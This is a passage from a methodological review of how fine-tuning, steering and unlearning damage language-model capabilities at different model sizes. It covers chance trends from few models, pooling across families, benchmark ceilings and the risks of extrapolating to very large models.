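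Steering has the same problem with layers and coefficients. Raj chose a layer for each model and behavior but searched the same coefficients, from −2 to 2, in every model. That range might be too narrow for a much larger model, since the intended behavior in Hao and colleagues' Llama 3 70B kept increasing up to a coefficient of about 6. Anyone who extends Raj's procedure to several sizes should set the range by relative strength, or the search may stop before steering reaches its full effect in the larger model.

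### Few sizes and many test questions

With only a few model sizes, a steady trend can easily appear by chance. Suppose that size has no effect and that the measured capability loss varies randomly from model to model. Three models can then come out in six orders, all equally likely. The loss rises steadily with size in one order and falls steadily in another, so the probability of a steady trend is one third. In general, the probability for k sizes is 2/k!, or 1/k! if the researcher predicted the direction in advance.

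| Sizes compared | Steady trend in either direction | Steady trend in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Replication across model families makes a trend much harder to attribute to luck. If a researcher tests three sizes in each of three families, the chance of seeing a steady fall in all three by luck is 1 in 216. But the chance that at least one family shows a steady trend in some direction is 70%, so reporting only the family with the clearest pattern provides little evidence. In both of Domingues and colleagues' two pairs, the larger model kept more of its coherence, which has a one in four chance of happening by luck.

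Testing many abilities creates the same risk. Thede and colleagues' detailed results cover 19 abilities and three size groups. If size made no difference, about three of the 19 would still show losses falling steadily from the smallest group to the largest by chance. They describe losses concentrated in smaller models for about five abilities, including citation and keeping to an output format. That is not many more than three, and some of these patterns are looser than a steady trend, so chance would produce them more often.

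These calculations cover only random variation. Luo and colleagues' forgetting scores on MMLU rose steadily across four model sizes. That pattern is fairly unlikely to be luck, but the models' different starting scores could produce it every time.

A large benchmark does not make up for a small number of models, because more questions only measure the same models more precisely. Suppose that quirks of training typically shift each model's capability loss by 3 points in one direction or the other. A test with 1,500 questions adds a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The measured difference between one small and one large model is then typically off by

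√(2 × (3² + 1.3²)) ≈ 4.6 points

With 15,000 questions, the sampling error falls to about 0.4 points, but the error in the difference is still 4.3 points. Training two models of each size and keeping the shorter test would reduce that error to 3.3 points, which no number of extra questions could achieve with one model per size.

Results can vary widely between training runs. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on Korean with six seeds and found that their remedy removed between 4.6% and 46.6% of the forgetting, so a study with one seed could have greatly underestimated or overestimated its effect. Thede and colleagues tested each trained model three times, but this averages out only the noise in testing. Even repeated fine-tuning doesn't capture variation from pretraining, because developers usually release only one model of each size.

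*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual recall, is a good example of how to treat trends based on few models. Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. The main analysis has 384 data points, but they come from only 16 models in four families. Each family has only three to six sizes, so they treat the trends within families as descriptive. Accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for each tenfold increase in size in three of the families and by 0.37 in Qwen3. They attribute part of Qwen3's steeper slope to the smallest of its three models, which scored only 0.05, near the bottom of the scale.

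### Pooling families into size groups

Researchers with too few models per family sometimes sort all their models into small, medium and large groups. If the groups contain different families, this can create a trend that exists in no single family. Thede and colleagues' medium group has a model from each family, but their small group has no Llama model and their large group has no Gemma model.

Suppose that every Gemma lost 11.3% of its score for knowledge and skills and every Llama 4.3%, the averages for those families, and that Qwen lost nothing, so that size has no effect at all. Losses in another ability, working in several languages, followed a different pattern. For these, suppose that every Llama lost 29%, the worst figure for that family, that every Qwen lost 16%, the figure for the 80B model, and that Gemma, which was largely unaffected, lost nothing. The group averages would then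 be:

| Size group | Loss in knowledge and skills | Loss in multilingual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.7% | 8% |
| Medium | 5.2% | 15% |
| Large | 2.2% | 23% |

Larger models would seem more robust in one column and more fragile in the other, although size has no effect in either. Thede and colleagues did not draw these conclusions. The safer method is to compare sizes within each family and then average the differences. A regression can do this by giving each family its own baseline:

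loss = family baseline + b × log(parameters)

Estimating three baselines and one slope from seven models leaves little data to show how reliable the slope is. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that family differences are too large to ignore. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in recall across all 16 models, but 74% to 94% within individual families.

### Tests that miss the damage

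Most studies test only a few abilities. Thede and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier studies of forgetting against a list of 14 kinds of ability. Seven of these went untested in all 13 studies, including tool use, consistency over several turns of conversation, work with long documents, and citation. Thede and colleagues saw the clearest advantage for larger models in citation, so narrower tests could miss a benefit of size as well as a cost.

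A test that is too easy can make a large model look undamaged. Suppose a large model assigns 99% probability to the right answer to a question, a small model assigns it 60%, and an intervention cuts the odds of the right answer to a quarter in both. The probability falls to 96% in the large model and 27% in the small one. If the test only records whether the model's preferred answer is correct, the large model still scores full marks on this question, but the small one may now get it wrong. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing questions for each model so that all the models start with about the same probability of the right answer.

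Ceilings also affect measurements of how much a model had learned. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that their 7B model's exact-recall score was already close to the maximum before unlearning. A larger model could have memorized the authors more firmly without scoring much higher. Two models with the same near-perfect starting score may therefore need different amounts of unlearning.

Cross-entropy loss has no such ceiling in practice, but it can be a poor guide to ability after fine-tuning. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, and they stress that this holds only when the pretraining data stay the same. Because fine-tuning adds different data, a rise of 0.1 nats might mean a larger loss of ability in one model than in another, which limits what studies that measure forgetting in nats can show about skills. *Replay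 on Demand* (2026), which uses a rise in loss to decide when a model should revisit old data, notes that such a measure detects only forgetting that raises the loss on the test text, so it depends on how well that text covers the abilities of interest.

### Predicting what happens in the largest models

Most public comparisons stop at about 70 billion parameters, while leading models have a trillion or more. That gap is about 14-fold, not much wider than the tenfold step from 7 billion to 70 billion. But much of the best-controlled evidence comes from far smaller models. Bethune and colleagues tested their formula's predictions only on models up to four times as large as those they had fitted it to, and a trillion-parameter model is nearly 800 times the size of their largest.

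Small errors in a fitted curve grow when it is extrapolated that far. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to different samples of runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because each implied a different limit below which the loss could not fall. The assumption about that limit can reverse a conclusion. When they compared two ways of arranging the layers in a network, one design stayed ahead at every size if they assumed both had the same limit, but the other appeared to overtake it beyond the sizes they had tested if each had its own.

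Bethune and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness. It predicts about 0.063 nats of forgetting for a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of scientific papers. The constant E accounts for 0.06 of this, and the part that depends on size accounts for less than 0.003. Because E was estimated from models of at most 1.27 billion parameters, the formula provides little evidence about how much forgetting would remain in a very large model.

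Extrapolating benchmark scores is harder still. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models score above chance only after training with a lot of compute. Experiments on small models can't show what an intervention would do to skills those models lack, so they may miss the damage that matters most to developers of large models.

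Mixture-of-experts models also make size harder to define. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it is the largest of the seven models in Thede and colleagues' study by total parameters and the smallest by active parameters. The total is probably the better measure if forgetting depends on how much information a model can store, but the active count may matter more if forgetting depends on how many parameters each training example changes. Smith and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by leaving mixture-of-experts models out of their main analysis, but their results may therefore not apply to such models. Researchers could test which count predicts capability loss by varying the total while holding the active parameters fixed, and then doing the reverse.
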